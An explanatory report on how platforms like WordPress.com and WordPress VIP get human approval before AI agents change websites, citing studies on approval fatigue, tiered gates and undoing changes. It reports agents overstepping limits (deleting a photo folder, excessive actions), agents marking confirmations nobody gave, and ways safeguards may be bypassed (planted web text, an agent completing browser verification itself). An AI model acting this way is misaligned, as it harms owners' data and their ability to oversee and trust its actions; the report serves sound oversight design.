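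The main weakness of agent-reported approval is that the same model both interprets the owner's answer and reports it. If it misunderstands the answer, the report will be wrong too, and WordPress.com has no second source to compare it with. (Text planted in a web page or comment can also lead an agent to skip the question.)

### When the AI application asks

The client, or AI application, can provide that second source. It can hold a tool call written by the model, show the person a prompt, and send the call only after they click to approve it. The application's ordinary code handles this step, so the model can't approve the call by writing that the person agreed.

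Oxygen XML's *Unsafe Tool Auto-Approval Preferences* describes a fairly complete prompt of this kind, in an editor for structured documents. Before the AI uses a tool that a plugin has added, the editor shows a box where the user can allow or refuse the call. The box gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and the arguments, which are the values the model has filled in. For the bakery's post, the arguments would include the status field, so an owner who expected a draft could see "publish" there before deciding whether to allow the call.

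Since the MCP specification only recommends such prompts, WordPress.com can't assume that a client shows them, and it can't tell from an ordinary tool call whether the client did. An owner may insist on prompts in their own client while an Editor on the same site uses a client that never shows them.

Products differ in how often they ask a person for approval. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* lists three modes for an agent that edits files and runs commands. The agent can ask before every tool call, ask only before making changes, or run everything without asking. Salesforce recommends starting with the second mode. Dust's *Customizable tool approval settings for MCP tools* (2025) describes settings that let a company's administrators decide whether a tool always needs confirmation, never needs it, or allows each user to select "never ask again".

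A person who clicks "Always allow" or "never ask again" sees one harmless call, but the choice also covers later calls with different arguments. Oxygen XML limits this for plugin tools by applying the choice only to calls that the plugin declares safe. However, a team can save its list of allowed tools with a shared project, so one person's choice can remove the approval prompt for colleagues.

On WordPress.com, the effect of "always allow" depends on how the company divides actions among its tools. In the September 2026 descriptions, a single tool handled every change to posts, pages and comments. If a client remembered choices by tool name, an owner who clicked "always allow" while creating a draft would also have allowed the agent to delete pages. With the separate tools that Anthropic's connector page listed in December, the owner can allow creation and keep the prompt for deletion. Allowing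 creation may still let the agent publish if the tool that creates a post also sets its status.

Wang and colleagues found that "always allow" clicks give an agent more freedom over time, and that only two of the 21 systems offered any way to reduce it. Someone who has used the same client for six months should review its list of allowed tools, since they are unlikely to remember everything on it.

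### When the person confirms on the platform

In step-up verification, the person gives a confirmation directly to the platform while the agent waits. WordPress VIP uses it for some sensitive changes. If an agent tries to change a site's domain, for example, the exchange may go like this:

1. The agent sends the tool call.
2. WordPress VIP pauses the action and returns a verification link.
3. The agent shows the link to the user, who opens it in a browser and completes the verification.
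4. The user goes back to the agent and tells it to continue.
5. The agent completes the original action.

The fourth step resembles agent-reported approval, but the user's message only prompts the agent to continue. The elevated token, a digital key for the sensitive action, never leaves WordPress VIP. If a model wrongly concluded that the user had finished verification, WordPress VIP should still refuse the action. The link also applies only to the action the agent attempted, so completing the verification doesn't give the agent wider access.

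WordPress VIP therefore has evidence of the confirmation that doesn't pass through the model. This is much better evidence that a person took part, but it doesn't establish that they understood the change. The company's instructions don't describe how much detail about the change the browser page shows. The safeguard also relies on the agent being unable to operate the browser. Some agents can, and one with access to the user's signed-in session might be able to complete the verification alone, depending on what it involves.

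Step-up verification may apply to actions that affect live traffic, access controls, security settings, domains, new versions of a site's code, or databases. People making these higher-risk changes in the WordPress VIP dashboard face the same check, so using an agent doesn't avoid it. WordPress VIP's *VIP MCP*, which covers the hosting tools, mentions the check for "some sensitive write operations", but the company's separate page on the content tools doesn't mention it. A newspaper on WordPress VIP would probably have to verify a change of domain but not the publication of an article, although a false article could harm it more than an hour offline.

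The extra effort is a plausible reason for the narrow scope. The user has to leave the conversation, open a link, verify, come back and tell the agent to continue. WordPress VIP includes advice for cases where the agent displays raw data instead of the link or fails to resume afterwards. This is manageable for a domain change once a year, but users are unlikely to accept it for two hundred image descriptions.

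The WordPress plugin *MCP Abilities Guard* can also make the site itself wait for a person's approval. The owner sets a rule for each ability, a site function that agents can call. The rule can let a call run immediately, hold it until a person approves it, or refuse it and tell the agent to stop trying. A single switch holds every deletion on the site for approval. Until the owner changes the default settings, the plugin lets every call run and only records it, to avoid breaking existing workflows.

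### A misread yes, an absent owner and fifty edits

Suppose the bakery owner reads the agent's text about the new opening hours and replies "looks good", meaning the wording. The model treats this as agreement to publish and sends a call with the status "publish" and `user_confirmed` set to true. The call meets WordPress.com's requirements, so the post goes live. A client prompt would give the owner a second chance to stop it, unless an earlier "always allow" had turned the prompt off. Step-up verification would be harder to miss, since an owner who thought they were still discussing the wording would wonder why they had to verify anything. The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask "Shall I publish this now?", which leaves much less room for error than "How does this look?"

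Suppose the owner schedules the agent to clear out old drafts every Monday at 3 a.m., while the owner is asleep. The model's instructions in the description are never to make changes without the user's approval. If the model follows them, it leaves the drafts alone. If it treats the schedule as consent, it sets the field to true, and WordPress.com receives a confirmation that nobody gave. A client prompt would go unanswered until morning, so people who run agents overnight have a reason to choose a mode without prompts. Step-up verification would also delay the action.

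Holding an agent's calls on the site, as *MCP Abilities Guard* can, works better for unattended work because the owner can approve or reject them later. On WordPress.com, connecting the agent through a Contributor account has a similar effect for new posts, regardless of what the model treats as consent.

One approval can also cover changes the person did not intend. Suppose a bakery moves and its owner agrees to replace the old address throughout the site. The agent sends fifty calls, each marked as confirmed. If the owner saw a list of all fifty pages, these are the changes they wanted. But they may have seen only three examples, and one of the other pages may be a history of the shop, where the old address was correct. WordPress.com would receive the same fifty calls in both cases, so it could not tell from them which had happened.

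An owner facing fifty client prompts will probably stop reading them or click "always allow", an effect known as approval fatigue. Each of WordPress VIP's step-up verification links applies to a single action, so fifty actions could mean fifty trips to the browser. It would be better for the platform to accept one approval for a fixed list of changes and reject anything else. WordPress.com's September descriptions don't mention such an option.

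A platform could also limit how much an agent can do on one approval. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* describes how the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase lets users limit agents that trade for them. Users can cap the size of each trade and the total over 24 hours, and can set a percentage loss at which the agent must stop until they turn trading back on. Coinbase enforces these limits on its own servers. A publishing platform could similarly stop an agent after twenty edits to live pages in a day. This wouldn't show that the owner had approved any of those edits, but it would limit how many pages the agent could change because of a misunderstanding.

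If an action changes after a person approves it, the approval no longer covers it, so a platform needs to tie each approval to the exact action it will carry out.

### Turning confirmation off

WordPress.com's public promises about when its agent asks for confirmation are no longer consistent. On 23 October 2026, Peduzzi wrote on the company's blog that the agent was "always checking with you before it changes anything on your site". By December, according to the WordPress page in Anthropic's connector directory, owners could choose whether the agent "asks before every change or goes ahead on its own". WordPress.com may have added the choice between those dates, or "always" may have described what happens when owners leave confirmation on.

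As of December 2026, neither the connector page nor the support guide *Enable MCP tool access for AI agents* makes clear whether agents must ask for confirmation by default. In May, the guide documented that write tools stayed off until the owner enabled them, but that default determines only whether the agent can make changes, not whether it must ask first. Owners should therefore check their own settings. They can also ask the agent for a throwaway draft and see whether it requests confirmation, though a request is only weak reassurance because a model may ask out of caution even when the setting doesn't require it.

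For self-hosted sites that connect through the Jetpack plugin, Jetpack has a general switch for its AI features and a separate switch, on another tab, for access by outside agents. Turning off "Jetpack AI" may therefore not disconnect Claude. Jetpack's page on these settings describes how to turn off agents' access and view their recent actions, but it doesn't mention an option to make agents ask before they act.

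Letting the agent proceed without approval is reasonable for some jobs. An owner who would type "yes" to every proposed image description without reading it loses little by turning the question off. Storing this choice also gives the platform a more accurate record, because it shows that the agent may act without asking. With agent-reported approval, a model that routinely sets `user_confirmed` to true makes it look as if somebody agreed.

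Once confirmation is off, the owner depends on permissions to prevent harmful changes. It would be sensible to switch off deletion, plugin changes and control over collaborators' roles before letting the agent work without asking. The agent also shouldn't be able to change the confirmation setting itself. Coinbase lets users adjust an agent's limits only through their own login, which requires a password and a second factor. As of September, WordPress.com's account tool listed only two operations that change anything, one for the user's profile and one for notifications.

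## Whether the person approving knows what will change

A platform can have good evidence that an owner approved a change even if the owner didn't know what they were agreeing to. Approval is informed when the person can see what the agent is about to do, how it will affect the live site and whether they can undo it, and has enough time to judge. If the bakery's agent asks to delete the Easter menu, for instance, the owner should learn that the page will go to the trash, where WordPress.com keeps it for 30 days, and that a button on the homepage still links to it.

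An owner may approve a change without understanding it for two reasons. Approval fatigue can lead them to agree without reading, or they can read the request closely and be misled because it omits a fact that would have changed their mind. Asking less often helps with fatigue but not with incomplete requests, and adding detail to make requests more complete gives a tired owner more text to skip.

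### Ten posts with broken pictures

A sensible-sounding change can hide a harmful one, as an accident at Wbcom Designs, a company that works on clients' WordPress sites, shows. Dubey (2026), in *AI Agents on Client Sites*, writes that on 29 November 2026 a publishing agent ran one of the company's own blog tools with its default settings. By default, the tool deleted a post's old featured image, the main picture that WordPress attaches to a post. It did this to ten posts that still used the old images as banners in their text, so they were ready to go live with broken pictures.

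Suppose the agent had first asked to "replace the featured image" on the ten posts. An editor who read the request carefully would have approved it, expecting a new image to take the place of the old one. The tool would still have deleted the old files. Dubey makes the same point about plan mode in Claude Code, in which the agent researches a task and writes a plan, and can't edit files until the person approves it. Reviewing the plan is a good time to point out that the agent has picked the wrong file. But a plan to replace an image doesn't mention deleting the old one, so someone who approves the plan also approves whatever the tool does by default.

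A prompt that showed the details of the tool call might not have helped either. Since the agent relied on the default, the setting that controlled deletion was probably missing from the call. Even an editor who knew about the deletion would also have needed to know that the posts still used the old files. The simplest way to find that out is for the tool to search the posts before deleting anything.

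Wbcom's tools are now meant to preview a change before making it, refuse when unsure, and never delete by default. After the agent finishes, further checks look for the damage that each kind of job tends to cause. Changing the default was probably more useful than rewording any request, because a safe default also protects people who don't read the requests.

Even a complete request helps only if the agent then does what it proposed. In The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the investor Nick Davidov says he let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, delete some temporary Office files. He says the agent then deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photos while trying to rename it. Davidov had understood the request, and more detail in it would not have saved the photos.

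### How often each failure appears in reported accidents

Both failures appear in a collection of accidents on people's own computers. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Of the 290, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled the causes of 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all of them, and reviewed its work.

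They judged that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 cases the user had let actions run automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. Most users in the larger group had switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session, rather than clicking "yes" without reading. An uninformative prompt might show the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

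We can't use these counts to estimate how often agents cause harm, because people post about disasters and rarely about uneventful use. The counts may also understate how often people approve requests without reading them, since someone who approved a bad request that way has little reason to mention it in public.

Website owners have one advantage over programmers because WordPress.com offers a list of named operations, and most people can guess what `posts.delete` does. A coding agent, by contrast, can delete a file in countless ways, some of them hard to recognise. Plugins are closer to the coding cases, because an owner who approves an update to a booking plugin also authorises code they haven't read. The Wbcom accident involved a tool built for blogging, but it was the same failure as the script.

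Owners also can't count on the agent to notice that something has gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where the reports recorded its reaction.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes approval fatigue to how much clicking its coding agent used to require. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue, because most of the prompts were probably for harmless commands that a careful reader would also have approved.

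An experiment by Anthropic is more informative. According to a summary by Hyrax, a website for developers, each of 1,053 testers was asked to approve a dangerous command during a coding session, and 143 of them (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier, an automated check that sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the same commands.

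Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it published these results while making that classifier the default. Testers may also be less careful than people working on their own projects. Fatigue seems to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why five in six testers missed the command early on. Some probably never read prompts, and others may have read this one without seeing the danger.

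The drop after 50 prompts is the worrying result for website owners, because someone who approves descriptions for 200 images one by one reaches that point a quarter of the way through.

People describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee objected to having to click something "every 10 seconds", and another said they would read nothing with three hours left before a deadline.

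The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, many of them recruited through professional contacts and social media. Its respondents also deal with commands and files, which most website owners never see. The habit of clicking through familiar requests should still carry over to website owners, since it depends more on repetition than on the subject. In the survey, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Owners may do the same, but only if they can tell from the request that something will disappear, which they could not have done at Wbcom.

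Skipping the reading is sometimes sensible. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted how closely they checked an AI's work to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Similarly, an owner who skims the proposed descriptions of twenty decorative photos risks little. But some participants didn't notice at the time that they had stopped checking. They kept prompting and approving, which felt like supervision, but looked only at whether the final result seemed to work.

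Reviewing an agent's work is also harder than it looks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe, and whether it has consequences they haven't thought of. A bakery owner who wants the new opening hours online before the shop opens is poorly placed to do all of that.

If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about a few things. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, compares a reviewer who approves a harmful request after approving 300 harmless ones with a reviewer who gets five requests and reads them all. Turan's results come from a model of a tiring reviewer, applied to data on agents' actions. They support the view that the safest number of requests is lower than one for every action, but Turan didn't test people,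 so the results don't establish how many requests a website owner can handle in a morning.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A request can describe an action accurately and completely, yet approving it can still cause harm because of what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user allows emails, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so the user approves the request and the auditor receives the raw rows that the user had said not to send.

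The same thing could easily happen on a website. Suppose the bakery keeps its supplier prices in a private post and has told the agent never to make them public. The agent copies a table from that post into a draft about wholesale orders, and a day later asks to publish "Wholesale orders: how it works". The agent's account has permission to read private posts, write drafts and publish. The owner can't tell from the title that the draft contains the prices.

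Hossain and colleagues tested how much people need to see to catch such cases. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each one of four approval screens. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, making 960 decisions in all. The first screen gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact details of the tool call, and the third added the user's original instructions and a full log of events. The fourth had the same facts as the log but combined them into a statement of the consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

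| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer than half as many harmful requests when the screen stated the consequence as when it gave a short description. Most of that reduction came from having the facts, which the log also provided. After adjustment, harmful approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the stated consequence than with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With only 20 people per screen, stating the consequence may have made no difference beyond showing the log.

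The experiment was also easier for reviewers than real approval work would be. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had good reason to stay alert, while a website owner might see one bad request in several hundred. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, too few to cause much fatigue. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, the consequence statement was no better than the log, and volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

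The scenarios involved email, shared documents and purchasing. The broad result, that people judge better when they can see where material came from, probably holds for publishing too, because shared documents are similar to website content. Reviewing would certainly take time there as well. At 33 seconds each, fifty page edits would take the owner almost half an hour.

### Showing the change before it happens

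For most page edits, the most natural way to inform the owner is to show the old and new versions side by side, with the differences marked. An owner who sees "open until 6 p.m." crossed out and "open until 5 p.m." beside it can approve or correct the change in a few seconds, without relying on the agent's summary. Programmers already work this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% said they review an agent's changes by hand, and one interviewee said they step in when an agent claims to have done something without showing the changes.

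Comparing the old and new text doesn't reveal changes in appearance, such as a photo that now pushes the booking button off the screen, so the owner also needs a preview of the whole page. *Axtolab AI Connector*, a WordPress plugin, can generate preview links that the owner can share, and its developers say that it stores snapshots from before and after every change an agent makes. The snapshots come too late to inform an approval, as a preview can, but they help someone who wants to reverse a change.

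The preview has to show the actual content that will go live. The website builder Wix tells agents that write social media posts to present the caption and image its tool returned, and to get explicit approval of the final post before delivering it (*Create and Publish a Social Media Post (with AI generation)*). It also forbids them to write their own caption and present it as the tool's. These are good rules, but they only work if the model follows them. A link to a preview page produced by the platform is safer, because the owner sees the saved post even if the agent describes it wrongly.

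A preview of the ten Wbcom posts would have shown the broken banners only if the tool had made it from a copy with the old images already deleted. A preview that only swapped in the new featured image would have looked fine. A written description works better than a preview for effects that don't show on the page in front of the owner. Hardly anybody would have agreed to a request that read, "Replace the featured image on ten posts and delete the ten old files. All ten posts still use these files as banners, and the banners will break."

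Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts also state whether and how the person can reverse an action, with stronger warnings when they can't. This would help website owners a good deal, because they can't be expected to remember that WordPress.com treats a deleted page differently from a deleted category.

Somebody has to work out what a change will affect, and an agent that didn't know about the banners couldn't have warned anyone about them. Hossain and colleagues therefore used separate software to record what the agent did, without relying on the agent's account. In a test without human reviewers, it flagged 107 of 120 violations. They also warn that a confident but wrong statement could make people less careful, so they linked each statement to the events behind it for the reader to check. For a website, that could simply be a link to each page that uses the image.

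### Approving similar edits together

Two of the chores Peduzzi suggests, adding image descriptions and correcting outdated details, involve repeating the same small edit. Instead of an approval prompt for each edit, the owner could get a single list showing the page, the old text and the new text, and scan it for any edit that differs from the rest.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps. Claude Code's users approve nearly all individual prompts but reject 39% of plans, and Hyrax infers that they read the plans carefully and click through the prompts by reflex. Another explanation is that a plan contains more to disagree with, and that rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started. Even so, users must be reading at least some plans to reject that many.

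Zhong and colleagues built a file system that takes grouping further by holding back all of an agent's changes from the real files until the user has reviewed the whole set. The agent can work freely but can't release the changes itself. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. The results provide less evidence about how well people read the final list, which could be long.

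On a website, a set of drafts or a test copy of the site can serve the same purpose. This works for edits to text and images, but not for anything that leaves the site immediately, such as an invitation email, because holding back the email also prevents the invitation.

Grouping changes can hide an exception among the routine ones. With the bakery's change of address on fifty pages, an owner who has checked ten correct replacements may well approve the rest without looking, including the mistaken one on the page about the shop's history. The agent could put doubtful cases at the top, in this instance any page that mentions the address alongside a date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* lists this kind of flagging among the useful forms of oversight, together with reviewing plans in advance and letting people modify a proposed action (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research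 Priorities* (2026)). Letting people modify a change is particularly useful for image descriptions, which often need only one word fixed.

Splitting the work into stages may also help. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only the end result, and they note that an early mistake can otherwise spread to every later step. An agent could correct the address on three pages, let the owner look at them, and only then propose correcting the other 47.

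### Letting small changes through and stopping serious ones

Tiered approval saves the owner's attention for the changes that need it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "Approval Gate" that checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of harmless ones, and sends whatever is left to a person. They sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and by whether anyone could reverse it. Theirs is a design, and they didn't test it on users. For the bakery, it might look like this:

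| Change | What the platform does |
|---|---|
| Saving a draft, adding a tag | Makes the change and records it |
| Correcting the address on fifty pages | Shows the owner one list to approve |
| Publishing a post, deleting an image that a page still uses | Asks about that change alone and states the consequence |
| Replacing the domain's mail records, inviting an Administrator | Refuses, so the owner has to do it in the dashboard |

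The idea of letting owners sort the changes themselves, since they know their sites best, did worse than expected when Yan (2026) tested it in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants lived in the United States and had no professional software background, which makes them more like typical website owners than the programmers in most other studies are. Each supervised the same simulated day, in which an assistant attempted 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, such as publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

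One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged as needing a decision. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Model chose when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
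| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approved the public travel post when asked | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Approved permanently deleting an old timesheet when asked | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked less of the excess than people who decided every time, by 20.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between people with their own rules and the model-assisted group was smaller, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

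The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves. Yan can't say why they approved more readily than the others. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already been careful, but the experiment didn't test that.

The prompts in this study described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount, but people still approved four in ten of the excessive actions even when they decided every case. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since an action can go beyond the task without doing harm. For example, nearly everyone was willing to let the assistant call the airport. The study also used a scripted day in which participants had nothing of their own at stake. Yan added people to the rules group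 after random assignment had ended, though the original random sample gave a similar result.

Website owners should decide in advance wherever the answer is already clear. An owner who never wants an agent to delete pages should switch deletion off, because an "ask" setting leaves the decision until a busier time. The "never" rules in Yan's study blocked 31 excessive actions without any prompts, but they also blocked 11 actions that the task required.

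### When a change lands in the wrong tier

The main objection to tiers is that they depend on sorting changes correctly. If a classifier labels a dangerous change "harmless", the owner never hears about it, which is worse than a prompt they might at least have glanced at. Anthropic acknowledges in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that its classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is unclear or the model has too little information about its environment, and that it sometimes blocks harmless ones. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that in Anthropic's own tests the classifier missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had really overstepped and wrongly flagged 0.4% of ordinary ones.

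Yan also built a classifier, separate from the experiment, that sorts tools by their names and descriptions. It failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut that to 11% but produced more unnecessary prompts. A classifier of this kind could easily have passed the Wbcom tool. If the tool's description mentioned only replacing images, the classifier would have had no sign of a deletion.

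In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, so even a flawed classifier would help an owner who clicks through approvals when tired. That supports using one for routine work, but the comparison is with people at their least attentive, and Anthropic says the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of serious changes. Even an accurate classifier isn't enough, because people may approve the actions it flags. The model in Yan's study flagged all seven excessive actions for review, and people then approved 46% of them.

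A publishing platform also has less need to guess what an agent's actions will do. A coding agent's commands can do almost anything, so software has to infer the effect of each one. WordPress.com carries out the operations itself, so it could apply fixed rules to their effects. For example, it could hold any deletion of an image that a page still uses, whichever tool the request came through and however it was described. This rule would have stopped the Wbcom accident without any judgement about risk.

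Fixed rules fail when the danger lies in what the words mean. Changing "contains nuts" to "contains no nuts" on a cake's page is a tiny edit that the owner can reverse in seconds, so a rule based on size or reversibility would let it through. The owner could name a few pages, such as those with allergens, prices and legal notices, on which every change needs its own approval, however small. This wouldn't guarantee that the new text is true, but somebody would at least look at it.

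## Drafts, trash and revisions: which changes can be undone

Owners will miss some of an agent's mistakes, however clear the request was. The harm depends on whether visitors have already seen the mistake and whether WordPress still has the earlier content. Automattic promised at launch that new posts would start as drafts and that deleted posts would go to the trash. Neither safeguard helps when an agent changes a page that is already online, and most upkeep consists of such changes. To undo them, owners rely on revisions, the earlier versions of a post or page that WordPress stores and can restore.

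### Draft by default and draft only

WordPress.com makes new posts drafts by default, as does WordPress VIP for its customers' agents. This keeps a post from being published just because an agent didn't set a status. It doesn't stop an agent that has concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the owner wants the post online.

An agent is draft-only if its account has no right to publish, as with a Contributor account. An agent with an Administrator account may save new posts as drafts by default, but it can still publish. An owner who has read that new posts start as drafts could easily mistake this agent for a draft-only one.

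WordPress publishes scheduled posts at the chosen time without further approval, and an owner who checks only the drafts won't find them. An agent can also publish an existing draft later, because the update operation accepts the same status field as the create operation.

The draft default doesn't cover everything an agent can create. WordPress has no draft state for categories or tags, so the agent adds them to the site immediately, although a summary table in the *WordPress.com MCP tools reference* lists "draft" as the starting state for new categories, tags, comments, posts and pages. A comment can wait for moderation if the agent gives it the status "hold", but a reply it creates as "approved" is public immediately.

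### Edits to pages that are already live

Visitors see an edit to a published page immediately. The agent can warn the owner only if it knows the page is live. WordPress VIP therefore tells agents to fetch a post and check its status before updating it.

An owner needs a draft of the change that can wait beside the live page until somebody approves it. WordPress doesn't offer this for an agent's edits. PublishPress' *WordPress 7.0 Has Much Better Visual Revisions* points out that version 7.0 still has no approval workflow, scheduled revisions or moderation queue for changes. PublishPress sells a plugin that adds these, so it has a commercial interest in pointing out the gap, but the gap is real. When a person edits a live page in the editor, WordPress saves their unfinished changes without replacing the published text. A platform could hold an agent's proposed edits in the same way, though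 WordPress.com's March 2026 reference lists no operation for this.

Without such a plugin, the agent can turn the page back into a draft and edit it there, but the page is offline in the meantime and visitors get an error. Alternatively, the agent can copy the page into a new draft and edit the copy. The owner then has to move the approved text across by hand, which is reasonable for a homepage but tedious for repetitive edits.

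Other changes reach visitors without anyone editing a page. If an agent rewrites an image's alt text or caption, WordPress.com applies the new wording wherever the site uses that image. If it changes a category's web address, the page listing that category's posts moves to the new address immediately, and existing links to it may break. The owner can restore the old address if someone remembers it.

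### What the trash keeps

People can restore trashed posts, pages and comments from the WordPress.com dashboard within 30 days. Since version 5.6, WordPress has restored posts as drafts by default, according to its developer reference for `wp_untrash_post_status`. The developer johnbillion (2020) explained that this lets people edit a post before it goes live again. It also stops a scheduled post from appearing unexpectedly if someone restores it after its scheduled date.

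Restoring trashed items as drafts is a sensible default, but it makes a large recovery harder. Suppose the bakery's agent trashes 200 old drafts and 30 live pages. If the owner restores everything, the site has 230 drafts, and their status no longer shows which 30 were live. The owner should identify those pages before restoring anything.

WordPress.com gives conflicting information about whether deleted media can be recovered. The tools reference and the launch announcement both list images and other files among the items that stay recoverable for 30 days. The support guide *Delete media files*, however, warns that files don't go to the trash and that deletion is "immediate and permanent". Georgetown University's *Deleting Media* gives editors of the university's WordPress sites the same warning.

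The confusion probably arises because WordPress can put media in the trash only on sites where that feature is on. On other sites, the `wp_delete_attachment` function deletes both the record and the file. WordPress.com may have turned the feature on for deletions by agents, or one of its pages may be wrong. WordPress VIP warns that the agent's call may fail on a host without a media trash, which would leave the file in place. Until WordPress.com clarifies this, owners should assume that deleted media can't be recovered and keep media deletion by agents switched off.

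The WordPress.com support guide also warns that files labelled "unattached" may still be in use. An agent asked to remove unused images could reasonably take the label to mean that no page uses them.

Repeating a deletion can also be dangerous, because `wp_delete_attachment` permanently deletes a file that is already in the trash. If a program calls this function, receives no reply and tries again, it could destroy a file that was still recoverable. WordPress VIP guards against this for posts by returning an error when an agent tries to delete one that is already in the trash.

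How much an owner can recover also depends on the connector. Sim's own WordPress.com connector includes an option to bypass the trash and delete a post permanently. Workato lets agents trash posts, pages and comments, and lists no operation for deleting categories or tags.

Leaving out that operation is a good idea, because WordPress has no trash for categories and tags. On WordPress.com, an agent that wants to delete one must set a second field, `confirm_permanent_delete`, as well as the usual `user_confirmed`. For a category, it must first look up its name and number of posts, so the owner can see how large the change is. The model fills in both fields, so the second is no better evidence of approval than the first.

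When an agent deletes a category, WordPress moves the category's posts to "Uncategorized" and its subcategories to the top level. WordPress.com's reply to the agent contains the old name, address, description and number of posts. The owner can use these to recreate the category but not to find out which posts belonged to it. They might remember if there were eight posts, but not if there were 400. The agent can prevent most of this problem by saving a list of the posts before it deletes the category, which takes a few seconds.

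### What a revision contains

WordPress saves a copy of a post or page as a revision each time someone updates it. To go back, a person opens the list of revisions, picks a version and presses "Restore This Revision". People used to have to compare versions in two columns of HTML code, but WordPress 7.0 shows the page roughly as it looks in the editor, with changes in yellow, deletions in red and additions in green. Version 7.1, from August 2026, added a more detailed timeline, according to Gutenberg Times' *WordPress 7.1 Source of Truth* (2026). This should make it easier to find the last version before an agent's edit.

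By default, a WordPress revision saves only a page's title, main text and excerpt, according to the developer reference for `_wp_post_revision_fields`. Developers can add some other fields, but not the web address, parent page, date, status or author. If an agent rewrites a page and changes its address, restoring the earlier revision brings back the old text but leaves the new address in place.

Many plugins keep information in custom fields, which are extra pieces of data attached to a post. *Framework for storing revisions of Post Meta in 6.4* (2023) describes how WordPress began to include these in revisions, but only where a developer opts in for a particular field. The example in that announcement is a product's price. On a site whose developer hasn't opted in, restoring a revision brings back the product's description and leaves the wrong price beside it. The featured image is stored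 in the same way, and in 2023 the WordPress developers said only that they might cover it later. (Even then, a revision would not have saved the posts at Wbcom Designs, where the tool deleted the image files themselves.)

An agent on WordPress.com can also set a field named `jetpack_seo_noindex`, which is a request to search engines to leave a page out of their results. The page looks the same to visitors, so the owner may notice only when traffic falls. Unless that field has been opted in to revisions, restoring the old text won't bring the page back into search results.

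A person can restore the earlier text of a WordPress post or page from a revision, but WordPress keeps no revisions of comments, image descriptions, categories or tags. WordPress.com's March reference describes updates as only partly reversible, with "previous values lost", which is accurate for the items without revisions but too pessimistic for the text of posts and pages. WordPress.com may have meant that the agent can't restore that text, since the reference lists no operation for revisions and the reply to an update contains only the new values. An owner who approves a list of old and new image descriptions should save a copy, since the list may be the only record of the old ones.

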